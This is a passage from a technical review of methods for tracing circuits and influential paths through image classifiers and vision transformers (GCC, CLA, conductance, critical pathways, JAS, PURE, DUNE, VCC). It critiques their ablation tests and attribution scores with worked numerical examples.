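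The links from B to D and from C to D also have a sensitivity of 1, since B and C each affect only one unit. Setting A, B or C to zero changes the logit by 0, 5 or 1 respectively, even though all three links have the same sensitivity. A sensitivity score shows only that one unit affects the next, so chaining these scores forward cannot show that the last unit affects the answer.

Kwon and colleagues worked forward because they wanted circuits for everything the network detects, including the sky behind a scoreboard. Starting from the class logit would have restricted them to what contributes to the label. Working forward also lets them look for concepts that images of different classes share. They separately tested whether the circuits matter to the output by removing them.

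### Removing the circuits

Kwon and colleagues took 100 random ImageNet images and set all the units in the discovered circuits to zero. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of random units, and the same number from outside the circuits. The table gives the mean logit in each condition for four convolutional networks.

| Network | Intact | Circuit units removed | Random units removed | Units outside the circuits removed |
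|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

In ResNet50, removing the circuits lowers the logit by 10.76, about seven times as much as removing random units. The ratio is about three in ResNet101, four in VGG19, and slightly under two in MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones. The averages over networks in the paper's text and table don't quite agree, so the individual values are a better guide. In all four networks, removing random units lowers the logit more than removing units outside the circuits, as expected, since a random selection can include circuit units.

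A lower logit doesn't necessarily mean a different answer. If the logits of all 1,000 classes fell by 10, the softmax probabilities wouldn't change. The results for transformers are more informative because Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy there, reasoning that layer normalisation can hide changes in the logits. Removing the circuits reduced accuracy from 76.61% to 58.47% in ViT-B/32 and from 81.92% to 36.92% in the Swin Transformer, which computes attention within local windows. Accuracy fell from 62.19% to 23.78% in the image half of CLIP, which classifies a picture by finding the text description that best matches it.

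Removing random units left the three models at 77.19%, 81.34% and 59.75%. The supplement does not report a test that removes only units outside the circuits. The circuits matter more than random units in all three transformers, but ViT-B/32 still classified most of the images correctly with its circuits removed. It must either have other ways to recognise the same objects or rely substantially on parts of the model outside the circuits.

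### Whether the comparison is fair

The controls have the same number of units as the circuits. Kwon and colleagues don't report matching them by activation size or layer, and both could matter a great deal.

Circuits start from units that are unusually active for the image, and later units join because they lose activation when an active unit is removed. A random unit in a ReLU network may well be at zero already, and setting it to zero then changes nothing. Zeroing the control units therefore probably removes much less activation than zeroing the circuits, and some of the gap between 6.41 and 15.66 in ResNet50 may come from this difference alone. A fairer control would draw units from the same layers with activations similar to those of the circuit units.

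Depth is a further complication because the circuits grow forward and may contain disproportionately many late units. In ResNet50's last block, the network averages each channel over its grid and multiplies the result by the class weights, so removing a highly active channel there can directly change a logit. If an early channel is removed, later layers may compensate.

Kwon and colleagues also did not test removing the same number of the most active units in each layer, chosen without using links. This is the comparison most relevant to maximum-activation paths. If the logit had fallen as far, the links would have helped people read the circuits but done little to identify the units that matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows one way to make the random baseline more informative.

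*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its language-model circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of links, which shows how much random selections vary. Those sets match the circuits only in size, so they wouldn't settle the question about activation either.

Kwon and colleagues present the large drop from removing circuit units as evidence of faithfulness, and the small drop from removing outside units as evidence of completeness. Other researchers use these terms differently. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) call a circuit faithful if the model still performs its task when restricted to that circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests faithfulness in this sense by replacing everything outside the circuit with average activations, and uses "completeness" for the effect of removing the circuit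 itself.

By those definitions, the main GCC result concerns completeness. When Kwon and colleagues removed units outside the circuits, they removed only as many as the circuits contained, and the rest of the network continued to work. They never tested a circuit with everything else removed, so their experiments are evidence that the network depends on many of the circuits' units, but not that the circuits are enough to produce its answer.

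### Changing the cut-offs and removing links

Kwon and colleagues repeated the ResNet50 test with preliminary sensitivity thresholds at the 95th, 90th, 80th, 70th and 60th percentiles. They expected looser thresholds to produce larger drops, but report that the drop stayed roughly the same. They suggest that this is because only a small part of the network is active for any one image and the rest is redundant. They recommend a threshold between the 90th and 95th percentiles, since looser ones add computation and superfluous circuits without a larger effect.

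The evidence for this is incomplete because the table lists only four circuit results for the five thresholds. Their mean logits are 6.41, 6.60, 10.42 and 6.92, and the third hardly fits the claim of consistency. The table's average drop of 5.66 can't be right, because the missing logit would have to be about 26, far above that of the intact network. The results for the random controls are complete, and their drop grows only from 1.51 at the 95th percentile to 1.98 at the 60th.

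The choice of reference images may matter as much as the cut-offs, since both the root units and the semantic flow scores depend on it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that adding or replacing a few example images can change a circuit unpredictably. They ran simpler selection methods on many random subsets of the examples and kept only the units that the methods chose consistently. For "African crocodile", this kept a unit for teeth and dropped one for birds. They didn't test GCC, and Kwon and colleagues don't report what happens to their circuits when the dataset changes.

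To test the links themselves, Kwon and colleagues also deleted links in the last block of ResNet50, starting with the highest sensitivity scores, and separately inserted them in the same order. Deleting the top links steadily reduced performance, and inserting them improved it. The older gradient-based method of Rajaram and colleagues had slightly steeper curves, meaning its highest-ranked links had more effect. This is unsurprising because its scores include influence on later layers, while the sensitivity score covers only the next layer. Kwon and colleagues respond that their method separates individual concepts instead of producing a single circuit, and that the extra information it extracts explains its larger overall drop in the deletion test. The tests cover only the last block, where very little of the network comes after a link.

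### What people made of the circuits

In a user study, 33 participants rated the circuits on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 3.65 for relevance to the image, 4.0 for covering its different concepts, and 4.45 for representing several images at once. Kwon and colleagues attribute the lower relevance score to circuits for backgrounds and other secondary features. In a comparison with the Visual Concept Connectome, an earlier method that links directions in activation space instead of single units, 70% of participants agreed that GCC captured more meaningful and diverse concepts.

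More than 90% of the participants found the connections appropriate, but the method partly guarantees this result. It keeps a link only if the two units share an above-average number of top images, and the diagrams illustrate each unit with four of its top 10 images. People then see similar pictures at both ends of a link and agree that they belong together. They can't tell from the pictures whether the network uses the link or whether a discarded link mattered more.

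Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that some strong links remain hard to interpret even after filtering, because the sensitivity score reflects the model's computation rather than human categories. They also warn that one concept may be spread over several circuits, especially with strict cut-offs. Switching off a single "sky" circuit might then leave the network able to detect sky through another, and the small effect would be weak evidence of how much the network relies on sky.

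## Weighting activation by its effect on later layers and the output

A chain of strong links can lead nowhere, as the link from A to E did, because a sensitivity score covers only the next layer. The alternative is to choose an output, such as a class logit, and score every unit by its contribution to that output. The usual score is activation times gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the output would change if the unit's activation rose slightly while the other units in its layer stayed the same. For a channel, one multiplies the two at each position and adds up the products:

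$$\text{score}_c=\sum_{(x,y)}a_c(x,y)\,\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}}{\partial a_c(x,y)}$$

In the small network used earlier, D = B + 0.5C, E = A and the logit equals D. The scores are:

| Unit | Activation | Gradient of the logit | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| E | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The scores in each layer add up to 6, the value of the logit, and each score equals the drop in the logit when that unit is set to zero. The highest score in each layer gives the path from B to D, which the logit depends on. Percentile ranking also gives this path, but only activation times gradient would switch to A and E if the logit were equal to E instead.

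Unlike a maximum-activation path, the score doesn't depend on a pooling rule or on how units are scaled. Each position has its own gradient, so no pooling is needed, and rescaling a unit changes its activation and gradient by inverse factors, which cancel. A negative score can show evidence against a class, which a ReLU activation can't do by itself. For each image, one forward run and one backward run (the calculation that training uses to adjust weights) give the scores of all 5,484 channels in InceptionV1's nine mixed layers. Removing the channels one at a time would take 5,484 runs.

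### When the scores don't add up

The sum is exact in the small network because that network is linear. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the current activation, but removing a unit sets its activation to zero, and the output may not change linearly over that range.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives an example of saturation. A unit has an activation of 2, and the next step caps its value at 1. A small increase in the activation doesn't change the output, so the gradient and the score are both zero. Yet the output depends entirely on this unit, and setting it to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

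Biases cause the opposite error. Suppose a unit with activation $y$ feeds an output of $\max(0,\,y-1)$. At $y=1.1$ the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so the score is 1.1, eleven times the whole output. The difference is the constant −1, which belongs to no unit in the layer below. (Dhamdhere and colleagues place their version of this example just below the threshold, where the gradient would actually be zero. The overshoot they describe occurs just above it.)

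Curvature can make the sum of the scores wrong even when each score is correct. This can happen in transformers, whose attention layers multiply activations together. If an output is P × Q, with P = 3 and Q = 2, the gradient is 2 with respect to P and 3 with respect to Q. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives both units a score of 6, and removing either one does lower the output by 6. But the scores add up to 12, twice the output.

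Integrated gradients, a common remedy, raises the activations gradually from zero to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way. For the capped unit, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the range and 0 over the second half, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the correct value. In the product, P and Q now score 3 each, for a total of 6.

The basic reason for scoring a set of units jointly is that a unit's score depends on which other units are raised with it. In the earlier example, units P and Q both have an activation of 5 and feed a target capped at 5. Raising them together gives each a score of 2.5. If P rises alone while Q stays at 5, the target stays at its cap and P scores zero.

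Dhamdhere and colleagues apply the same idea to the input. They fade the image in from black and, at each step, multiply a unit's gradient by the change in its activation. The total is the unit's conductance:

$$\text{Cond}_y=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the black image) to 1 (the full image). The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the black image, even if the output changes nonlinearly or saturates between them. Computing conductance requires a separate set of gradients for every step of $\alpha$.

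*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, describes the same trade-off. Gradient methods take little compute but rely on a local linear approximation, while methods that remove links one by one and check the output avoid much of that approximation but take more compute. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of a language model, still uses the simple product. It ranks MLP units by activation times a modified gradient and checks the highest-ranked ones with integrated gradients. Replacing the activation in that product with its difference from the activation on another input left the order of the top 50 units unchanged and kept 944 of the top 1,024.

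### How well the scores predict removal

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the scores with the effects of removing channels from a network with InceptionV1's architecture. For each score and each of 100 ImageNet images, they removed the ten highest-scoring channels one at a time and recorded the drop in the logit of the predicted class. The correlation between score and drop was 0.07 for activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for activation times gradient.

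They warn that this test favours activation times gradient, because removing a single channel is much like measuring its gradient with a large step. The figure for activation shows only that activation is almost useless for ordering the ten most active channels by importance. Those ten could still matter more than an average channel.

Another of their tests has less of this bias. They chose a few channels for telling five ImageNet classes apart, trained a small classifier on those channels alone, and repeated this for four sets of classes. With ten channels, average accuracy was 49% when they chose by activation, 76% by activation times gradient and 82% by conductance, compared with 20% for guessing. A channel that is highly active for every class would rank well by activation but wouldn't help tell the classes apart.

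When channels were removed in order of conductance, the network's prediction changed after only 3.7 removals on average, and never after more than 16.

A unit that clearly prefers one class isn't necessarily important either. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, describes experiments in which most units had little effect on accuracy when removed, and the size of the effect did not correlate strongly with how selective a unit was for a class. A path may therefore include units that are easy to name but that the network doesn't need.

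### Cross-Layer Attribution

Scoring every unit against a logit gives a ranking for each layer but doesn't connect the units. Cross-Layer Attribution (CLA), the 2024 method of Rajaram and colleagues, applies activation times gradient to pairs of units in adjacent layers. For an earlier unit $m$ and a later unit $n$, the score is

$$\text{attr}(m,n)=\operatorname{mean}_{x}\;|a_m(x)|\cdot\frac{\partial\,\lVert a_n(x)\rVert_2}{\partial a_m(x)}$$

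where the mean runs over a set of example images of one concept, and the L2 norm reduces the later unit's activation map to one number. A large score requires the earlier unit to be active and the later unit to be sensitive to it. The scores for two layers form a table called the attribution matrix, with a row for each earlier unit and a column for each later one. For mixed4b and mixed4c in InceptionV1, it has 512 rows and 512 columns.

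The algorithm then looks for a set of $k$ units per layer with strong connections to each other:

1. In the first layer, add up each unit's scores over the whole next layer and keep the $k$ units with the largest totals.
2. In each later layer, keep the $k$ units that receive the largest total from the units already chosen in the layer before.
3. Sweep backward. Starting from the second-to-last layer, choose each layer's units again, this time by their total score into the chosen units of the layer after.
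4. Sweep forward, choosing each layer's units again by what they receive from the chosen units of the layer before.
5. Repeat both sweeps until the set stops changing.

The sweeps can correct poor early choices. In the small network with $k=1$, the attribution is 8 from A to E, 5 from B to D, and 1 from C to D. Step 1 picks A, and step 2 picks E. If D and E form the last layer, the sweeps change nothing and CLA returns the same misleading path as ranking by activation. If the third layer is the logit, the backward sweep starts from it. D contributes 6 to the logit and E contributes 0, so D replaces E, and then B replaces A. The next forward sweep keeps B and D, and the algorithm stops.

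CLA thus finds units that affect the answer only if the last layer in the search connects to that answer. Rajaram and colleagues defined the search without the output because they wanted circuits for concepts that no output represents. They test causal effects after the search.

The scores depend on the scale of the later unit, as GCC's sensitivity score does, so a unit with naturally large activations can be selected for the circuit partly for that reason. With three or more layers, each sweep chooses a layer's units by their links on one side only, which can weaken their links on the other. The procedure is not guaranteed to find the best set of units or, in principle, to converge.

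Rajaram and colleagues regard the fixed shape of the circuit as the main limitation. The user sets the number of units per layer, $k$, in advance, so the circuit includes $k$ units from a layer even if only one is important. The exact choice of $k$ seems to matter little. When they rebuilt circuits from scratch for successive values of $k$, the overlap between each circuit and the next, measured as shared units divided by all units in either one, never fell below 0.85. But the successive values were close together, so this rules out sudden changes in the circuit but not gradual ones.

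### Recovering the car circuit

Rajaram and colleagues ran CLA with $k=5$ over the layers mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d, using 100 photographs (25 each of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars). The resulting 15 units included all four from the hand-traced circuit. According to the paper, the other 11 also respond selectively to car features.

This is a strong result for the known units, since five random picks from mixed4b would include all three known units there only about once in two million tries. It is weaker evidence for the eleven additional units. The hand-traced circuit was not meant to be complete, so it can't show whether they belong, and their selectivity for cars doesn't establish that they have any influence.

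They therefore also measured the effect of the whole circuit. They replaced the activations along its paths with those from a picture of bananas and measured how much the network's class probabilities changed for images of sports cars. The CLA circuit had a larger effect than random units, units chosen by their weights, or units chosen by attribution to the car classes. The last comparison is somewhat surprising, because attribution to the output targets what the test measures. One possible reason is that units chosen separately in each layer may be only weakly connected to each other, and the test works by disrupting connections.

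### The CatFish test

In an ordinary classifier, nobody knows for certain which intermediate concepts the network uses. Rajaram and colleagues built a dataset, CatFish, whose labels are combinations of concepts. They formed 20 pairs from ten ImageNet classes, such as tabby cats, pajamas, sports cars and loafers. Each image contains one small picture from each class of a pair on a plain background, and its label names both classes, for example "tabby-pajama". They then trained InceptionV1 further on 60,000 such images.

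A network can classify these images by detecting each object separately and combining the results. To find the units for one concept, the researchers ran CLA on the last three layers, using 25 images that contained the concept twice, such as two tabbies. They compared the selected units with three other sets of the same size: random units, the units with the largest weights, and the units with the strongest activations on the same images. The last set is a maximum-activation path with $k$ units per layer.

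They tested each selection by edge pruning, which blocks what the selected units in one layer pass to the selected units in the next:

1. Run the network normally and store all activations.
2. Set the selected units in the first layer of the circuit to zero and compute the second layer.
3. Restore every second-layer unit outside the circuit to its stored activation.
4. Run the rest of the network and read its answer.

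Pruning random units or units with large weights had a negligible effect. Pruning the most active units clearly reduced accuracy on classes that contained the concept, and pruning the CLA units reduced it much more. Pruning either of these two sets slightly raised accuracy on classes without the concept, because the network stopped wrongly predicting labels that contained it.

Rajaram and colleagues found that the most active units overlapped little with the influential ones. The gradient term in CLA screens out units that are active but have little effect. The most active units still did far better than random ones, so a ranking by activation probably includes some influential units along with others that have little effect.

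It is unclear how much worse the ranking is, because edge pruning favors CLA. CLA chooses units in adjacent layers for the strength of their connections, and edge pruning cuts those connections. An active unit might have a large effect through second-layer units that aren't on the list, but step 3 restores all of those units. Setting each selected unit to zero everywhere would have been a fairer comparison.

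The pattern of errors after pruning is better evidence that the circuits correspond to concepts. When the researchers pruned the sports-car circuit and showed images labelled "sportscar-loafer", the network gave roughly equal probability to every label that contained a loafer, which suggests it could still recognize the loafer but not the car. Pruning larger circuits removed more of a concept, and the probability of the right label fell gradually as the researchers added units to the circuit.

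Circuits for whole labels also shared units with the circuits for their parts. The circuits for "tabby-pajama" and "tabby-joystick" had five units in common across three layers, and the images that most strongly activated these units showed tabbies. However, CatFish makes such reuse likely because several labels share each concept and the plain background removes most other cues. Rajaram and colleagues also tried CLA on a less artificial problem, misleading text in photographs of traffic lights.

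### Units that are informative but not highly active

A unit that is highly active for every goldfish can explain why the network outputs "goldfish", but not why it might process two pictures of goldfish differently. *NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) searches for units with the most mutual information about the output, meaning those whose activations most reduce uncertainty about it. In principle, the method works backward from the output, choosing in each layer the units with the most information about those already chosen in the next. That search takes too much computation in practice, so *NeuCEPT* compares each layer directly with the output.

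In Inception-v3, this weighting picked out unit 322 in a late layer, which wasn't among the most active units for goldfish. The unit separated pictures of a single goldfish from pictures of a shoal, and was active for only one of the two groups. Unit 305 also separated pictures of a single bee from pictures dominated by flowers.

Vu and colleagues argue that averaging attribution over a class can also miss such units, since a unit that is active in only some of the pictures has a low average. This is a good reason to look at variation within a class before choosing one path for it. The examples show that unit 322 distinguishes two kinds of picture, but one would have to change the unit to find out whether the network's output depends on that distinction.

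### Why a smaller network can give the same answer for another reason

All the methods so far score units or pairs and assemble a path from them. Another approach is to search for the smallest set of units that reproduces the network's output when everything else is set to zero. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can fail because removing active units can switch on others that were at zero for the original image, and these can produce the same output.

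Suppose the small network has another second-layer unit, F = max(0, 6 − A), and the logit equals D + F. For the original image, A is 8, so F is 0 and the logit is still 6. Removing A, B and C lowers D to 0 but raises F to 6, so the logit is again 6. A network reduced to F alone therefore gives the right output, even though F contributed nothing to the original logit and all the units that did have been removed. The search would return F as the critical unit.

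Khakzar and colleagues demonstrated this in VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet images. They wrote a pruning algorithm that repeatedly removes the least important active unit and leaves units at zero in place. When only 10% of the units remained, about 69% of them had been at zero before pruning. Because they designed the algorithm to produce this failure, the result shows that such solutions exist, not that they are typical. Distillation Guided Routing, an existing method, adjusts a gate on each unit until few remain open. About 8% of the units it kept had been at zero when all gates started fully open, and the share was higher when the gates started at random values.

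They also optimised images to raise the network's output while restricting the network to one path. For a photograph of figs, paths chosen by contribution produced images of figs, even with 98% of the units excluded. Most paths found by pruning produced images close to noise.

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) report a related problem with explanations that highlight pixels. They optimised which parts of an image to reveal so that the network would keep predicting the original class. They then switched off enough of the channels that mattered most to the original prediction to cut its probability on the full image by at least half. In convolutional networks, the optimised pixels still kept about 80% of their score. The network was evidently reaching the same class through a different internal computation, so a matching answer doesn't establish that a simplified input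 or network preserves the original one.

### What holds for paths chosen by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues avoid newly activated units by scoring every unit in the intact network first. They use either the absolute value of activation times gradient or integrated gradients with 50 steps, and keep the highest-scoring units. A unit with zero activation scores zero under both rules, so F could not enter the path.

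They justify the second rule with the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the effect of adding a unit over every possible combination of the other units in its layer. The number of runs needed to compute it exactly doubles with each additional unit, so they approximate it with integrated gradients. They rank units across the whole network, so a path can have many units in one layer and few in another, unlike a CLA circuit.

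Their main theorem concerns a network in which only the units on the path can vary. They hold every other unit at its original activation, which differs from setting it to zero. If all the units on the path have positive activations, this reduced network is exactly linear within some distance of the image. The reason is that a ReLU bends only where its input crosses zero. Let $z_j$ be the input to unit $j$'s ReLU. The distance to the nearest bend is

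$$\min_j\;\frac{|z_j|}{\lVert\nabla_x z_j\rVert_2}$$

and this is greater than zero if no $z_j$ equals zero. Units chosen by contribution always have positive activations, so the theorem applies to them.

The theorem would apply equally to the path from A to E, whose units are both active and both irrelevant to the logit. Khakzar and colleagues therefore prove a property of active units, and choosing by contribution is one way to find such units. The theorem doesn't show that the path is sufficient for the answer, or that the linear region is large enough to contain any noticeably different image.

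Its practical use is to make a heat map from the path's gradient, which stays constant within that region. To test such maps, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring pixels, retrained the network on the damaged images and measured how much accuracy fell. On Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.242 for integrated gradients on pixels and 0.099 for the version that uses the path (lower is better). Grad-CAM, a standard heat-map method, scored 0.096 without finding a path. The paths evidently lead back to pixels that matter for the task, but the test can't rule out that other units do too, or do so better.

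### Choosing one unit per block in a vision transformer

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested 13 methods for scoring parts of an input on eight networks and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers. The paper covers heat maps rather than paths, but its finding is a reason to test path methods on transformers separately.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, applied this weighting to paths with one MLP unit in each block. They first scored units individually by integrated gradients and found that the top units clustered in some blocks. The pattern across blocks was almost reversed between two models with the same architecture, ViT-B/16 and MAE-B/16, which was first trained to fill in hidden patches of images. They concluded that individual scores don't show how information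 passes through the whole model, so they required a unit from every block.

To score a path, they scale all its units together from zero to their actual activations $\bar w_1,\dots,\bar w_N$ and combine the gradients along the way. With $F$ as the probability of the correct class, the joint attribution score is

$$\text{JAS}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bar w_n\int_0^1\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{\partial F(\alpha\bar w_1,\dots,\alpha\bar w_N)}{\partial w_l}\,d\alpha$$

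The algorithm builds a path through ViT-B/16 one block at a time, because an exhaustive search would have to compare $3072^{12}$ paths. It tries each unit in the first block and keeps the one with the highest score, then tries each unit in the second block together with the one already chosen, and so on. This takes 36,864 evaluations, each with 20 values of $\alpha$. Because the algorithm never revises a choice, it can miss a first-block unit that matters only in combination with a later one. CLA's backward sweep is designed to correct such errors.

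A path can also get a high JAS from strong activation alone, which weighting by effect should prevent. Ordinary integrated gradients multiply each unit's activation by that unit's own average gradient, and the total equals the change in $F$ between the path at zero and the path at full strength. JAS multiplies each activation by the gradients of all the units on the path. Suppose two units have activations of 9 and 1 and average gradients of 0 and 0.05. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.05, but the JAS is (9 + 1) × (0 + 0.05) = 0.5, and nine-tenths of it comes from a unit with no effect. Wang and colleagues report an average JAS of 1.0086 for ViT-L/32, which is more than any probability can change.

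### Removing the most active path

In the removal tests, which don't depend on the formula, Wang and colleagues set the units on each image's path to zero and measured the change in accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. They compared their method with choosing the most active unit in each block, which gives a maximum-activation path with $k=1$, and with Influence Pattern, an earlier method that multiplies the gradients from each unit to the next. The table gives the change in percentage points.

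| Model | Most active units removed | Influence Pattern units removed | JAS units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B/32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 |
| ViT-L/32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 |
| MAE-B/16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 |

In the three ordinary vision transformers, removing the maximum-activation path barely changed accuracy. Removing the JAS path, which has the same number of units (12, or 24 in ViT-L/32), did reduce accuracy, so the path's small size doesn't explain the result. Doubling the activations of the JAS path raised accuracy by 2.04 to 7.28 points, while doubling those of the most active units lowered it by 0.33 to 1.00 points.

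Part of the advantage comes from JAS choosing units using the probability of the correct class, which the activation ranking doesn't use. Doubling units that support the correct class fixes some mistakes, but this method can't improve a classifier unless the labels are already known. The comparison also lacks a path made of the unit with the highest individual attribution in each block. That path would use the same label, so including it would show how much the joint score adds to activation times gradient.

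Wang and colleagues counted how often each unit appeared on the paths of a class's 50 images. Certain units recurred within a class, and classes with similar meanings tended to have similar units on their paths. The same issue affects these results, because images of one class share a target, and some of the agreement would arise even if they had little else in common.

### Keeping only the path

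In a pruning test, Wang and colleagues used 40 images of each class to find the units that appeared most often on that class's paths. They then classified the remaining ten images with other MLP units set to zero. Accuracy was 54.1% when they kept only five MLP units in each of 12 blocks, compared with 53.2% when they chose the five by activation.

The gap of less than one point is hard to reconcile with the large differences in the removal test. The two tests measure different things, since a unit can be dispensable in an intact model and still useful once most of the others are gone. But the choice of units may also barely matter here, because the attention layers and the residual stream remain intact and may account for most of the accuracy. Wang and colleagues don't report a control that keeps five random units per block, or one that keeps no units.

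They interpret the results as a sign that most MLP units are redundant and that a few carry the critical information. Keeping more than five units per block reduced accuracy, which they take as evidence that some units are harmful. However, they choose a separate set of units for each class and test it only on images of that class, so the choice of units leaks information about the correct label. A small set may leak more than a large one. A usable pruned model would need one set of units for all 1,000 classes, chosen without knowing the image's class.

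## Tracing concepts that are spread over several units

Every path and circuit so far has used single units as nodes. That works well if each unit responds to one concept and each concept has its own unit, but real networks often break both conditions. For example, a path through InceptionV1's cat-and-car unit can run from a cat unit in the previous layer to a car unit in the next, joining two unrelated concepts. The network may also spread one concept over many units in a layer. A path with one unit per layer then includes at most one of them, and that unit may carry only a small part of what later layers use.

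### Two units that both respond to dogs and wheels

Suppose that $d$ and $w$ are the strengths of a dog and a wheel in an image, and that a layer has two units:

$$G=2d+w,\qquad H=d+2w$$

| Image | $d$ | $w$ | $G$ | $H$ | $2G-H$ | $2H-G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Dog beside a bicycle | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Truck | 0 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 0 | 21 |

A maximum-activation path for the dog would go through G, the most active unit, and one might name G "dog" even though it is more active for the truck than for the dog. Neither unit alone can separate the two concepts, but combining them can, since $2G-H$ equals $3d$ however strong the wheel is, and $2H-G$ always equals $3w$.

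A later dog unit could compute $\max(0,\,2G-H)$. For the dog image, activation times gradient gives scores of 12 for G and −3 for H. A method that keeps only positive links, as GCC does, would draw a link from G alone and omit the subtraction that stops the dog unit from responding to trucks.

Weighted combinations can't fully separate concepts when there are more concepts than units. Suppose a third concept, grass, adds its strength to both units. Grass of strength 3 then gives $G=H=3$, but so does a faint dog beside a faint wheel ($d=w=1$), so no combination of G and H can tell these images apart. This is superposition, which also occurs in the layer after InceptionV1's car unit. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives this shortage of units as the main reason for polysemantic units. It also describes networks that have enough units but whose concepts still overlap, as dog and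 wheel do in G and H without the grass.

### Splitting a unit by what activates it

One remedy starts from the layer below. If that layer has separate dog and wheel units with activations $d$ and $w$, their contributions to G are (6, 0) for the dog and (0, 7) for the truck. G's activation is nearly the same in both cases, but it comes from a different unit in each.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use this difference to split a polysemantic unit into "virtual" units:

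1. Find the 100 images that activate the unit most.
2. For each image, score every unit in the layer below by its activation times the gradient of the polysemantic unit's activation.
3. Group these lists of scores with k-means, usually into two clusters. Each cluster centre represents one virtual unit.
4. For a new image, compute the same scores and choose the nearest centre.

In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, PURE separated images of hairy dogs from images of mazes for unit 2, and printed letters from orcas for unit 1381. Dreyer and colleagues evaluated the clusters by cropping each image to the part that activated the unit and comparing the crops using CLIP, which places similar pictures close together. PURE's clusters were better separated than those from an earlier method that groups images by all the activations in the unit's own layer, partly because those activations also reflect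 everything else in the picture. For example, unit 1028 responds to vegetation on the horizon, but its images produced dissimilar activations across the layer because some also contained boats or airplanes.

Clustering improved the CLIP distances for most units, but the improvement was large for only a few hundred of the 2,048. K-means with two clusters always returns two, so a split alone is not evidence that a unit is polysemantic. The method also handles units with three meanings poorly, and Dreyer and colleagues found some of these. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) describes a score for ranking the most promising candidates before detailed analysis.

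Pictures also don't always show whether two clusters are two concepts. Unit 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, although the unit may be responding to the same feature in both. PURE also assigns each new image to only one virtual unit. For the dog beside a bicycle, the contributions to G are (4, 2), which is closer to the dog's (6, 0), so PURE would choose "dog" even though the wheel accounts for a third of the activation.

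PURE sorts images without changing the network, so one can't switch off a virtual unit. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, build the split into the network. Channel 1660 of ResNet-50, for example, responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. To split such a channel, they make one copy for each concept and remove from each copy the incoming weights that mainly serve the other concept. A third copy subtracts whatever the first two share, so that the total stays the same. Across all the channels they split, each new channel's activation was 114% or 125% of the original's for its own concept, and between −9% and −21% for the other. The method needs class labels to find the two concepts.

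In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) drop that requirement. They cluster the contributions from the layer below with HDBSCAN instead of k-means, and divide the unit's incoming weights among subunits that add up exactly to the original. They tested this on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and scored how similar a unit's top 100 images are in the model's representation. The average score rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.9 for the subunits, while classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The best-scoring sparse autoencoder, a trained substitute that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few features at a time, reached 56.9 and lowered accuracy to 82.9%. Transcoder features, another trained substitute, scored 35.8 with 79.7% accuracy.

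These are strong results for separating the meanings of one unit. However, Bağcı and colleagues split each unit independently, so several units can produce subunits for the same concept, and the method does not connect them.

### Concept directions and the links between them

The combination $2G-H$ is a direction in the layer's activation space, given by one weight per unit. A circuit can use directions as its nodes, so one node can involve every unit in the layer. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) builds such a circuit from 50 images of one class.

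They first divide each image into segments using the network's activations, because segments based on colour might not match anything the network represents. Starting with the last selected layer, they group neighbouring positions with similar activations. They then divide each segment using the activations of the layer before, and repeat this down to the earliest layer.

To find concepts, the method blanks out everything except one segment, enlarges that segment to the full image size and runs it through the network. It averages each channel over positions, then uses k-means to group the results for all segments from the same layer into 25 clusters. It discards the small clusters and takes the centre $q$ of each remaining cluster as a concept.

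The links come from a directional derivative, the rate at which something changes as one moves in a chosen direction. For the earlier concept, Kowal and colleagues train a linear classifier to tell its segments from random images. The classifier's weights give a direction $v$ in layer $j$. For each segment $x$ of the later concept, they measure whether a small step along $v$ would bring the activations in layer $l$ closer to that concept's centre $q_l$:

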